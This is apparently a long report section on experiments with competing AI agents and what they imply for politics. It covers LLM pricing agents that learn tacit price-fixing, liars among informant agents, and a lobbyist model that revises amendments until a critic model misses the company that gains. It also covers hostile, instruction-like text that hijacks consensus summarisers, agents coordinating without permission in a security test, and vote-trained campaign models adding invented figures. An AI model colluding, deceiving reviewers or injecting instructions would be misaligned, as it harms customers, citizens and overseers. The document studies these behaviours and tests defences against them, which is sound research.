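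Geiger and Halfaker examined cases in which one bot undid another's edit to an article, across seven language editions of Wikipedia, and found that 95.8% were routine upkeep of redirects and links between languages. The bot whose edit was undone did not respond in 93.9% of cases, and only 1.48% belonged to exchanges in which two bots undid each other's work more than twice on one article. There were a few real fights, and in the two longest, the same two bots each undid the other 41 times on a single article.

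Both researchers had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but they published their data and code. Their evidence is persuasive because two bots in conflict should keep responding to each other's edits, and most pairs did not. It also fits Wikipedia's rules, which require owners to get approval for each task before a bot may edit articles and allow administrators to block bots that misbehave. In politics, too, a record of one agent replacing another's text would not show that the two were in conflict.

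### From a dispute over code to a dispute over policy

Usually only one version of a program or a law can be in effect, so agents with incompatible instructions about a bill would also undo one another's work whenever they succeeded. But some of the hostility among Anthropic's agents came from not knowing why their work kept disappearing, and explaining the clash often helped to end it. Rival lobbies already know that they have opponents, and an explanation would do less to end a conflict between people who understand each other perfectly but want different laws.

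Anthropic's agents could also ask a human to choose a language. A company usually has a manager who can make that choice, and everyone there has some interest in a program that works. In a consultation, the regulator decides, but both sides are trying to influence the regulator, and in an election voters decide only on polling day.

A user might be glad that an agent gave up its assignment after losing a fair contest, but a political party would probably see this as disloyal and look for a more stubborn agent. This selection pressure, which Hammond and colleagues describe, could undo some of the progress from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5. But the experiment may exaggerate conflict, because its instructions left no middle option, while a tax rate or a safety standard can often be set between two demands.

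Another difference is that Anthropic's agents could interfere with one another directly because they had access to the same machine, while agents that two lobbies run on separate systems normally have to work through the official or the public. The closest political counterpart would be a draft bill that several ministries' agents can edit. In that case, an approval step like Wikipedia's could reveal the incompatible instructions before the agents start work.

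## Experiments on collusion among competing AI agents

In Anthropic's dispute over software, rival agents damaged one another's work, but rivals can also harm everyone else by colluding. Researchers have studied collusion mostly in simulated markets, where they can calculate the prices sellers would charge if they competed or formed a cartel. Politics has no such benchmarks, so applying the results to parties and lobbies requires further argument.

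### The standard test

In each round, every agent sets a price for its own product, and a formula then determines sales. Cheaper products sell more, but some customers still buy a more expensive one and others buy nothing. The agents see the results and set new prices, often for hundreds of rounds.

Economists compare the outcome with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the equilibrium price of a single round. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the products would charge. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive. The collusion index shows where the sellers' average profit π falls between the profits at these two prices:

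Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

Here π_N is the profit per seller at the competitive price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price, so an index of 0 means competition and 1 means the full profit of a cartel. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a market with four sellers whose product costs 1 to make. Each seller earns 0.0815 a round at the competitive price of 1.331 and 0.2011 at the monopoly price of 2.054. If the sellers earn 0.176 on average, the index is 0.0945 / 0.1196, or 0.79.

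The same calculation works with prices, and an average price of 1.91 gives 0.80. But the two results can differ, because sellers that charge more than the monopoly price lose so many customers that their profits fall.

In this market, a seller that cheats on a cartel by cutting its price to 1.50 while the other three keep the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08. If the cut led to permanent competition, it would be worthwhile only for a seller with a discount factor below about 0.54.

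In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested two sellers that used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude. They still learned to charge prices above the competitive level, and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own before returning to high prices. But Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can exploit it, so it was unclear whether real firms would use such programs.

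### Two sellers run by GPT-4

Language models don't need training for each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each agent received its costs, the results of the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and it could communicate only through its prices.

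Fish and colleagues instructed all the agents to maximise long-run profit, then added one of two passages. The "profit" version repeated that they should not do anything to undermine profitability. The "undercutting" version invited them to try risky or aggressive prices and noted that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times.

Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the profit version, sometimes above the monopoly price. Total profits in those runs came close to the most a monopolist could have earned. Agents with the profit version also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the undercutting version did not give agents new knowledge. A shopkeeper could therefore cause high prices by accident with a harmless-looking instruction. Asking the model would not help much, because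 ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

The effect of the wording seems more robust than the high prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit version again led to higher prices, with 76% of its runs ending above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the undercutting version, the average price was below the competitive price.

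Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the agents' notes. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. The researchers had also erased the agent's other notes, but erasing them can't alone explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

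Each agent's price also tended to follow its rival's. When a rival charged 1 unit less, an agent with the profit version charged about 0.10 less in the next round, compared with 0.02 for the undercutting version. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with agents rewarding a rival's high prices and punishing its low ones.

### Patience, information and the number of sellers

In theory, a cartel needs patient members who can see what the others charge. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025), using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period, and varied how much of their competitors' price history the agents could see.

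| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data and one with less | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
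| Patient agents on a larger and a smaller model | 21% |

Most of these results fit the theory, although three sellers raised prices more than two did. The last row suggests that not every difference between rivals protects customers. The larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed, so their unequal ability may have helped them coordinate.

Anthropic reported that collusion doesn't always break down with five sellers. It placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, where all had the same wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models from every major developer behaved similarly in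 a simulated auction with an optional chat channel.

Anthropic's agents matched one another's prices to the penny even when they could not communicate directly, by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it published no index values, and sellers with identical costs might also charge identical prices when competing. The agreed minimum prices are stronger evidence of collusion.

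Details unrelated to the market can also affect the results. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026), the same kind of two-seller market produced different results in English and in Portuguese. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that read the full record of past prices and posted a new price every round kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. They did so even when the cheapest seller won every customer, which should give sellers a strong reason to undercut each other. Agents that read only a summary of the market and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

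Firms will probably also keep adjusting an agent's instructions until it earns more. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, automated this process. In each of three rounds, a language model studied the results of several two-seller markets and rewrote the sellers' instructions. Total profit hardly changed, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level. The improvement carried over to markets the rewriting model had not seen. Tian had forbidden the model to use the instructions as a secret channel, and it settled on general advice such as keeping a stable discount relative to the rival. But both sellers received the same rewritten instructions, which would happen with real rivals only if, for example, they hired the same consultant.

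### Markets that mix different models

Drexler expects collusion to be easier among similar systems, so buying from different developers might seem to prevent it. Lee tested this with the cheapest models from four developers. Each combination of four sellers played 20 runs of 200 rounds, without communication. These are some of the results:

| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
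| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers' index was negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, not because they competed. The customers who stayed paid more than a cartel would have charged. But in the market with one seller of each kind, the average price was close to the competitive level.

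Mixing models made no reliable difference overall. The average index was 0.31 for mixed markets and 0.40 for uniform ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Lee argues that it matters more which models are in the mix. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, the highest opening price on average, and markets that included them tended to end up more collusive than uniform markets of the same models. But the evidence for any particular mixture is weak, because no effect remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested.

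The seller that pushes prices up is not necessarily the one that profits. Among the three models that colluded, Gemini earned the least in mixed markets because its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. A regulator that penalised only the seller that raised prices first would miss the sellers that gained most.

### Whether the agents punish cheats

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel*, argue that sellers are a cartel only if they would punish a member that cheats, which high prices don't show. To test for punishment, they copy a running market and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round. They then compare the rival's next price in the copy with its next price in the original.

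For example, suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and, in the copy, one of them is forced down to 1.63. If the rival also drops to 1.63, it has matched the whole cut and its response is 1. A seller that cares only about its current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut, so only a stronger response counts as punishment. Q-learning programs had a response of 1.3, well above that range.

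Tran and Yu also trained one version of a small language model against a rival that always copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. Both versions learned to charge twice their costs, and when each was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Tran and Yu then forced one copy in each pair to cut its price by 10%. The model trained against the copying rival did not respond, so cheating was profitable, while the model trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, so cheating lost money. A regulator looking only at prices and profits could not have told the two pairs apart. The punishment appeared in only four of nine training runs.

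Among nine pricing agents that had instructions but no such training, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their main findings hold for GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu ran few sessions, each with at most 150 rounds instead of 300, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

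Tran and Yu also challenge the evidence that Fish and colleagues drew from prices that follow each other. They instructed a model to care only about the current round, which left it no reason to punish anyone. Its prices still followed its rival's, with a coefficient of 0.21, about twice what Fish and colleagues found for GPT-4 with the profit version.

The experiment with replaced notes is more convincing, because it concerns an agent's fear of retaliation, not whether its rival would actually retaliate. An agent may keep its price high to avoid retaliation that would never come. Lee's results fit this explanation, since after round 30 Claude and Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at the opening 3.00, so high that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents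 described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Customers pay too much whether or not the sellers punish cheats, but high prices are likely to last longer if they do, because the cartel can then survive one seller's attempt to undercut it. Without punishment, prices should fall once a seller tries a lower price and finds that it earns more.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling agents not to collude is the simplest remedy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from a written ban.

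Published rules with penalties worked much better in the same study. The two firms chose how much of several goods to produce and could collude by dividing the goods between them. A public rulebook listed the offences, the penalties and the ways to regain good standing. One program checked the market results for signs of collusion, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. The average severity score fell from 3.1 to 1.8, and severe collusion fell from half of the 90 runs to about 5.

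The first of two other remedies Garra tried was to deduct expected damages (the damages a court might award multiplied by the chance of being caught) from the agents' profits. This brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the difference between the two versions of the instructions. Damages that grow with the overcharge give a seller a reason to lower its price, but in the economic model behind this remedy, a fixed fine does not affect the price a cartel eventually settles on. For example, if a court awards three times the overcharge, overcharging is unprofitable when the chance of being caught exceeds one in three.

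The second remedy, adding a third seller that behaved randomly, had the strongest effect. Prices fell below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller, as one would expect if nobody was enforcing the high prices. But Garra tested the remedies on a single model and calls the evidence preliminary.

Agents have also broken rules together outside markets. In September 2026, Shi, Zhang and Yang reported that pairs of AI agents had jointly broken a reviewing rule. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated without permission during a security test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

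### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best check on these simulations comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied how profit margins changed when stations began using pricing software. According to Lee's summary, margins in local markets with two competing stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

This contrast is useful because stations that adopt software might differ from others in many ways. If the software only helped a station find better prices or cut its costs, a single adopter should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the two programs affected each other's prices, though it doesn't show whether they punished price cuts. The pattern also fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that a language model and a Q-learning program failed to sustain collusion.

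Other evidence suggests that both sides do not always need the software. Lee cites Brown and MacKay's finding that prices can rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. Neither result is about language models. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms started using language models to set prices too recently for researchers to have much public data.

### What corresponds to a price in politics

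In these experiments, each seller sets a price that its rivals can see and customers pay. Votes are a poor equivalent because one party's share can rise only if another's falls, so two parties can't both raise their shares the way two sellers can both raise their profits. They can collude only over something else that both value, such as donations, lower campaign costs or silence about a shared failure.

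A subsidy for donors is a closer equivalent. Suppose two parties receive money from an industry that gets a subsidy. Either party could win votes by promising to abolish the subsidy, much as a seller wins customers by undercutting, but as with the pension shortfall, both are better off if neither does. AI agents that drafted the parties' programmes might each learn, without communicating, to leave the subsidy alone, and taxpayers would pay for it.

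Researchers could also adapt the collusion index to the two groups' agents in the regulator example. Suppose each group's submission contains ten errors. Agents that compete expose eight of the other side's errors, and agents that collude fully expose none. If the agents being tested expose two, the index is (8 − 2) / (8 − 0), or 0.75. An experimenter could calculate this by planting the errors and measuring how many the agents expose when they compete. In a real consultation, nobody knows how many errors the submissions contain, so a low number of objections might mean collusion, weak agents or good evidence.

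Parties could also divide territory, as the firms did in the study of published rules. If two campaigns' agents each stayed out of the other's strongholds, voters there would hear from only one side. But competing campaigns also avoid districts where they have no chance, so the pattern alone would not prove collusion. Tran and Yu's method could help researchers test for it in a simulated election, by forcing one agent to campaign in its rival's stronghold and seeing whether the rival retaliates elsewhere in a way that also hurts its own campaign.

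Several conditions that helped the sellers collude are weaker in politics. The sellers got exact results after every round, while parties must rely on polls between elections and may not know who was behind an attack. But many elections have only two serious competitors, and a new party usually finds it much harder to enter than Garra's third seller did. Agents that bargain over votes in a legislature can talk openly and need different tests.

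The remedies would also be harder to apply to political parties. The rulebook worked because an outside program could observe the whole market and impose penalties that the firms couldn't change, but parties in government can change election law and the budget of the body that enforces it. If both main parties benefited from their agents' restraint, neither would have much reason to pay for an investigation.

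## Experiments in which AI agents mislead other AI agents

Rivals that don't collude may try to deceive whoever makes the decision, which increasingly means deceiving software. If a legislator's AI assistant drafts amendments from material that lobbies send, or an agency's AI summariser selects which submissions an official reads, a lobby can mislead the person by misleading the AI. Campaigns that try to shape chatbots' answers to voters also target AI systems.

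### Four informants, one of whom lies

Anthropic tested how well its Claude models notice a dishonest source. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe. The listener depended on four scripted informants that reported on overlapping parts of the situation. One informant lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions, and nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

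Because the informants' reports overlapped, the listener could identify the liar. If one informant reports that the north road is clear and two others report a flood there, the listener has a reason to doubt the first one's other reports too. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, including contradictory ones. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar's reports as soon as the liar has contradicted two other informants.

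Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the informant lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule.

A lobby's agent would be harder to catch than this informant, which did not adapt to the listener. It could tell the truth about everything others can check and lie only about what it alone knows. It could also submit the same lie under several names. The second rule would then exclude the honest source, because two others contradict it.

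### A fact that only one agent has

Siding with the majority also fails when the majority is honest but missing information. In another test, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had facts of their own that together favoured the better one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

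After a discussion, each agent voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. Four voters tossing coins would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so for most of the models, discussion improved the vote little or not at all.

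*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found the same weakness in a wider range of models, testing 15 of them on 65 such tasks. Groups were right 30% of the time, compared with 81% for single agents with all the facts. In one task, the agents had to choose where to shelter. They all knew that a bridge led to one of the towns, but only one agent knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. Agents could use such a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others knew. Larger groups did worse, and simple rules for the discussion helped substantially.

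People have this problem too. On three of the tasks, human groups reached 39% after discussion, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60%. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a review of earlier human studies, which found that groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone has than on facts only one member has.

### Why more suspicion fixes one failure and worsens the other

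A more sceptical agent will believe fewer liars, but it will also dismiss more honest agents who know something the others don't. Suppose an agency's summariser receives 100 claims that contradict everything else it has read, 50 from liars and 50 from honest witnesses. It makes 50 mistakes whether it believes all of them or none. To make fewer, it needs information that helps it tell the liars from the honest witnesses. A check that classified 90% of the sources correctly would cut the mistakes to 10.

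Anthropic makes the same point about human institutions. Courts, for instance, give less weight to witnesses with a stake in the outcome but still protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can get better at judging when to trust a source. This doesn't show that telling a given model to be more sceptical would have the same effect.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, put a liar into a group that needed to combine its members' separate facts. Five agents each saw part of a story in which characters moved an object from place to place. Together they knew enough to work out where it ended up, and two of them had seen the last move. In one version both witnesses were honest, and in the other, one of them lied. Yan and colleagues ran 120 stories on each of three models and counted how often at least three of the other four agents found the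 right place. The lie reduced this rate from 72.5% to 14.2%.

The second witness still told the truth, and the remaining agents mentioned both accounts about equally often. But by the last round, 71% of their statements endorsed the liar's conclusion and 25% endorsed the honest witness's. One reason may be that some of the lies were hard to refute. In a third of the stories, the liar claimed that the object had been moved again later, and these lies were the most damaging. An agent that saw someone put the object in a box can't easily disprove that somebody else took it out afterwards.

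The liar could mislead the others without taking part in the discussion. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, the witness made one false statement and left, and honest agents kept repeating the lie. The others found the truth in 31% of runs, compared with 78% when the witness left without giving any information.

Outside observers were more cautious than the participants but no better at finding the truth. Three observers with no evidence of their own read the finished discussions and voted. They reached a majority for the false answer in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, and for the true answer in 32 runs, compared with 31. An agency might welcome this caution if a wrong decision would be worse than none. But a lobby that wants to keep the existing rule would only need to confuse the observers enough to prevent a majority.

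### Separating advice from the decision

Models can fall for bad advice even when they can recognise it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had another model advise six recent models on 24 tasks, such as avoiding a fraudulent sales listing or choosing a safe change to a program. Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice cut it by about 41 percentage points. Yet when asked to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, the models gave bad recommendations an average of −0.47 and good ones 0.54.

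Warning the agent that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points, and keeping the adviser's arguments out of the decision recovered 36. The second method uses three separate queries. The model extracts only the recommended action from the advice in the first, rates that action without seeing the advice in the second, and chooses an action independently in the third. If its choice differs from the recommendation, the agent follows the advice only when its trust in the adviser, λ, exceeds its own estimated success rate, τ.

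Both remedies had a cost, since they reduced success by 16 to 17 points when the advice was good. The formula for trust helps explain why. If λ starts at 0.5 and the first recommendation gets a positive rating v, Robinson and colleagues' settings give

λ = 0.5 + v² / 4.

An agent that expects to succeed 70% of the time on its own therefore ignores a first recommendation unless it rates that recommendation at about 0.9 or higher. A rating of 0.6 raises trust only to 0.59. A legislator's assistant that followed this rule would ignore many deceptive lobbyists, but it would also ignore sound suggestions from groups it had not dealt with before.

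### What a source's record can add

Past accuracy is one way to tell honest advisers from dishonest ones. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models how four other agents had answered five earlier questions. One agent was always right, and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. The model wrote a profile of each agent's reliability before it saw the new question. On a test of 90 questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% with this method, compared with 84% when it saw only the agents' answers to the new question.

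The order of the steps mattered. Small models trained by Zhou and colleagues made little use of the record when they saw it at the same time as the current answers.

But relying on an agent's track record creates a new weakness. When the reliable agent gave a wrong answer and a previously unreliable one was right, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 points. A lobby could exploit this by being accurate for years and then lying once, about the rule it cares about most. It would lose its reputation, but the rule might be worth more to it. Track records also can't help much when a citizen writes to an agency for the first time.

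### A lobbyist model and its critic

The experiment closest to real lobbying is in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024). It used 4,439 pairs, each matching a summary of an American congressional bill with a company the bill might affect. One model played a lobbyist and wrote an amendment that had an innocent stated purpose but would secretly benefit its company. A second model played a critic. It saw the amendment and descriptions of 4 to 12 companies, compared the companies two at a time and ranked them by how much they stood to gain.

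Dogra and colleagues counted a deception as successful if the critic did not rank the true company first. If the critic did rank it first, the lobbyist received the critic's explanation, planned a revision and tried again, up to three times in all. In one illustration, a draft that favoured research on heart disease pointed to a company in that field. The revision referred instead to regenerative medicine, which would still have helped the same company.

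Critics identified the company behind 43% to 84% of first drafts, depending on the model. After the third attempt, this share had fallen by 14 to 42 percentage points. It fell most for the biggest model, Qwen 72B, from 84% to 41%. In a separate test, the share of this model's amendments that still delivered the intended benefit fell only from 96% to 84%. Human reviewers of a small sample mostly agreed with these automated judgements.

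Some of the fall came from the lobbyist having more tries, because each trial ended as soon as the critic was wrong. If every draft had an independent 84% chance of exposure, the critic would catch all three in 59% of trials. Qwen's 41% is lower, which suggests the feedback helped too. The scoring may also exaggerate the deception. If an amendment helped a competitor even more, the critic could correctly rank the competitor first, and the lobbyist would still get credit for deceiving it.

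Better critics identified more of the companies. When Qwen 72B checked a smaller model's drafts, it identified 75% of the companies at first and 48% after three attempts, compared with 61% and 36% when the smaller model checked drafts from the same model. Critics also did better with more information. In a test on part of the data, a critic that saw only company names identified 50%, while one that also saw descriptions of their businesses identified 62%. A legislature could therefore benefit from giving its checking software company accounts and lobbying records, and from not telling lobbyists how the software caught them. But the law often requires reasons to be disclosed, and an honest lobbyist needs the explanation to improve a draft.

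Dogra and colleagues told their lobbyist to hide the benefit and used models that are weak by current standards. Later work suggests that the underlying skill grows with capability. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) found that stronger models could spot ambiguous language and exploit it when their goals conflicted. The models that did so reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict. The same skill could help a critic find loopholes, so these results don't settle whether the lobbyist or the critic gains more from better models.

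### Hostile text in AI-run deliberation

A participant can also try to take control of the model that is supposed to summarise everyone's views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests this with opinions from a 2023 British experiment, where small groups answered policy questions and a language model wrote a statement of their consensus. The study replaced one person's opinion with hostile text and compared the model's statements before and after. It used seven models and 62 questions, and included only cases where the original statement matched the majority view.

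A single participant could often change the result:

| Original consensus | Hostile text for the policy: share that moved to agreement | Hostile text against the policy: share that moved to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79% | 49% |
| Opposed to the attacker's aim | 58% | 35% |

Part of the shift in evenly split groups is legitimate, because one honest change of mind can also create a majority there. Abandoning a clear majority is harder to justify. Text that resembled instructions to the model did more damage than emotional appeals or invented statistics, so the main weakness seems to be difficulty telling instructions from other text. In nearly all the models, attacks that matched the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those that matched left-wing pro-independence parties.

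The study then added three defences, one after another, to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first was a separate model that deleted suspicious submissions. The second reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a few short reasons, so that the summarising model did not receive the participant's own words. The third trained the summarising model to count the positions before writing its statement.

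| Defences in place | Statements with the wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Filter | 47.7% |
| Filter and short summaries of opinions | 41.6% |
| Filter, summaries and training to count | 20.2% |

The filter caught more than 99% of the hostile texts and deleted no genuine opinions, yet errors fell by only about 10 points. Most of the remaining errors probably came from the model's poor counting, not from the attacks. This would also explain why training it to count helped most. An agency that only needs to know how many people support a rule might do better to count the positions with ordinary software and use a language model only to summarise the reasons.

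With all three defences, about 15% of statements changed position even when nobody attacked. The summaries can also lose nuance or introduce errors, which matters if a citizen's submission contains a fact that nobody else has.

Each group contained only one hostile text, so the study doesn't show whether attacks from two rival campaigns would cancel out. Even if they did, the statement might no longer reflect what the other participants thought. The tests also covered only attacks written in ordinary language. If a filter's design is public, attackers could study it and revise their text until it passed, much as the lobbyist model revised its amendments.

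## Simulated elections with competing AI campaigns

Competing election campaigns can each keep adjusting their messages to win votes, whereas a hostile text in a deliberation has one chance to mislead one model. Researchers have simulated such campaigns on a small scale, with language models as the voters. They can run the same election with and without the AI campaigns, which is impossible with a real election. The results are reliable only to the extent that the models imitate voters accurately.

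### Training a campaign on voters' reactions

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether a language model becomes less honest as it learns to win votes. They used two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the biographies of 2,048 candidates for the US Congress, half for training and half for testing. (They ran similar experiments on sales pitches and social media posts.) Training went like this:

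1. The model reads a candidate's biography and writes two one-paragraph campaign speeches, each with its reasoning first. Its instructions are to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography.
2. Twenty simulated voters read both speeches but not the biography. Each is GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, playing a different character. They comment on the speeches and vote for one.
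3. El and Zou keep the speech that most voters chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and throw the other away.
4. They adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write speeches like the winners.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the voters' comments about what they liked in each speech. In both versions, the competitors are two drafts for the same candidate, although the voters' instructions describe two candidates.

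Each trained model then competed with its untrained original on the other 1,024 biographies. An even match would give each model 50% of the votes. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, scored the speeches for misconduct. A speech counted as disinformation if it included a number or quantitative claim that was not in the biography, and as populist if it used charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken".

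| Model | Votes against the untrained model | Speeches with an added figure | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% |

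El and Zou combine results from different models in their headline claim that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Llama with text feedback gained the 4.9 percentage points, while Qwen with rejection fine-tuning showed both increases and gained only 2.4 points.

The increases are also relative to a low starting point. Disinformation rose by 22.3%, from 5.7% of speeches to 7.0%, or about 13 more speeches in 1,024. Populist language rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about 34 more speeches. An extra 13 in every thousand might still matter to a campaign that publishes thousands of adverts, but more than nine in ten speeches contained no added figure even after training.

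### Which of the two increases is solid

El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models won more votes from this audience, with average gains of 4.8 points for rejection fine-tuning and 6.0 for text feedback. Disinformation fell by 12% for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning and rose by 2% to 8% in the other three cases, so on average it didn't rise. A model can therefore learn to win votes without inventing more figures, and whether it invents them seems to depend on the audience.

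The untrained Qwen model's rate of added figures was 5.7% in the first experiment and about 6.6% in the second. This model had not yet learned from any audience, so the 0.9-point gap is probably chance. A rise of 1.3 points is therefore weaker evidence of a real change, although all four trained models in the first experiment moved in the same direction.

The evidence on populism is stronger, since populist language increased in all eight comparisons across the two audiences. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

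Whether that counts as misconduct is a matter of judgement. El and Zou accept that populism can express real public sentiment, but they count it against a model that adopts it only because it wins approval. Their test can't distinguish between these cases. In one of the biographies they print, the candidate will "continue to fight for" conservative principles, so even a faithful speech about him might count as populist.

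El and Zou also set the two trained versions of each model against each other. The version trained with text feedback beat an even split by only 0.7 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Llama. Most of the advantage over an untrained rival was gone, but both versions still used more populist language than before training. This resembles the contest model, in which equal efforts cancel out but the resources spent on them are still lost, except that here voters bear part of the loss.

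### Why the instruction to stay faithful didn't work

The models were instructed throughout to stay faithful to the biography, but only the vote decided which speech they learned from. If a speech ignored the instruction and won, training made similar speeches more likely. The voters never saw the biography, so they couldn't penalize a speech for containing an invented figure.

A slight preference among the voters would be enough. Suppose a speech with an added figure beats one without it 60% of the time. If 5.7% of all drafts contain such a figure, 6.8% of the winning drafts will, and the model learns from the winners. Nobody has to want a less truthful campaign for this to happen. (The 60% is invented, since El and Zou don't report how often such speeches won.)

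Other explanations remain possible. Training on any large set of speeches might weaken a model's tendency to follow instructions, whoever picked the speeches. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen drafts would show how much of the change this explains, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones and with each other. The voters may also have preferred concrete writing, which tends to contain numbers. The scoring question is also narrow, since it would flag a speech that correctly worked out a candidate's years of service from the dates in his biography but miss a lie that contained no number.

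When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches through OpenAI's service, the company's checks rejected the job because it concerned elections. A campaign can avoid such checks by using an openly available model, as El and Zou did.

### Four weeks, 108 teams and 4,000 simulated citizens

El and Zou's campaigns learned from single votes on single paragraphs. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a much messier contest with human strategists. In 2025, 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities built bots to influence a presidential election in the fictional Republic of Kingston. The organisers assigned half the teams to the left-leaning candidate, Victor Hawthorne, and half to his right-leaning opponent, Marina Castillo.

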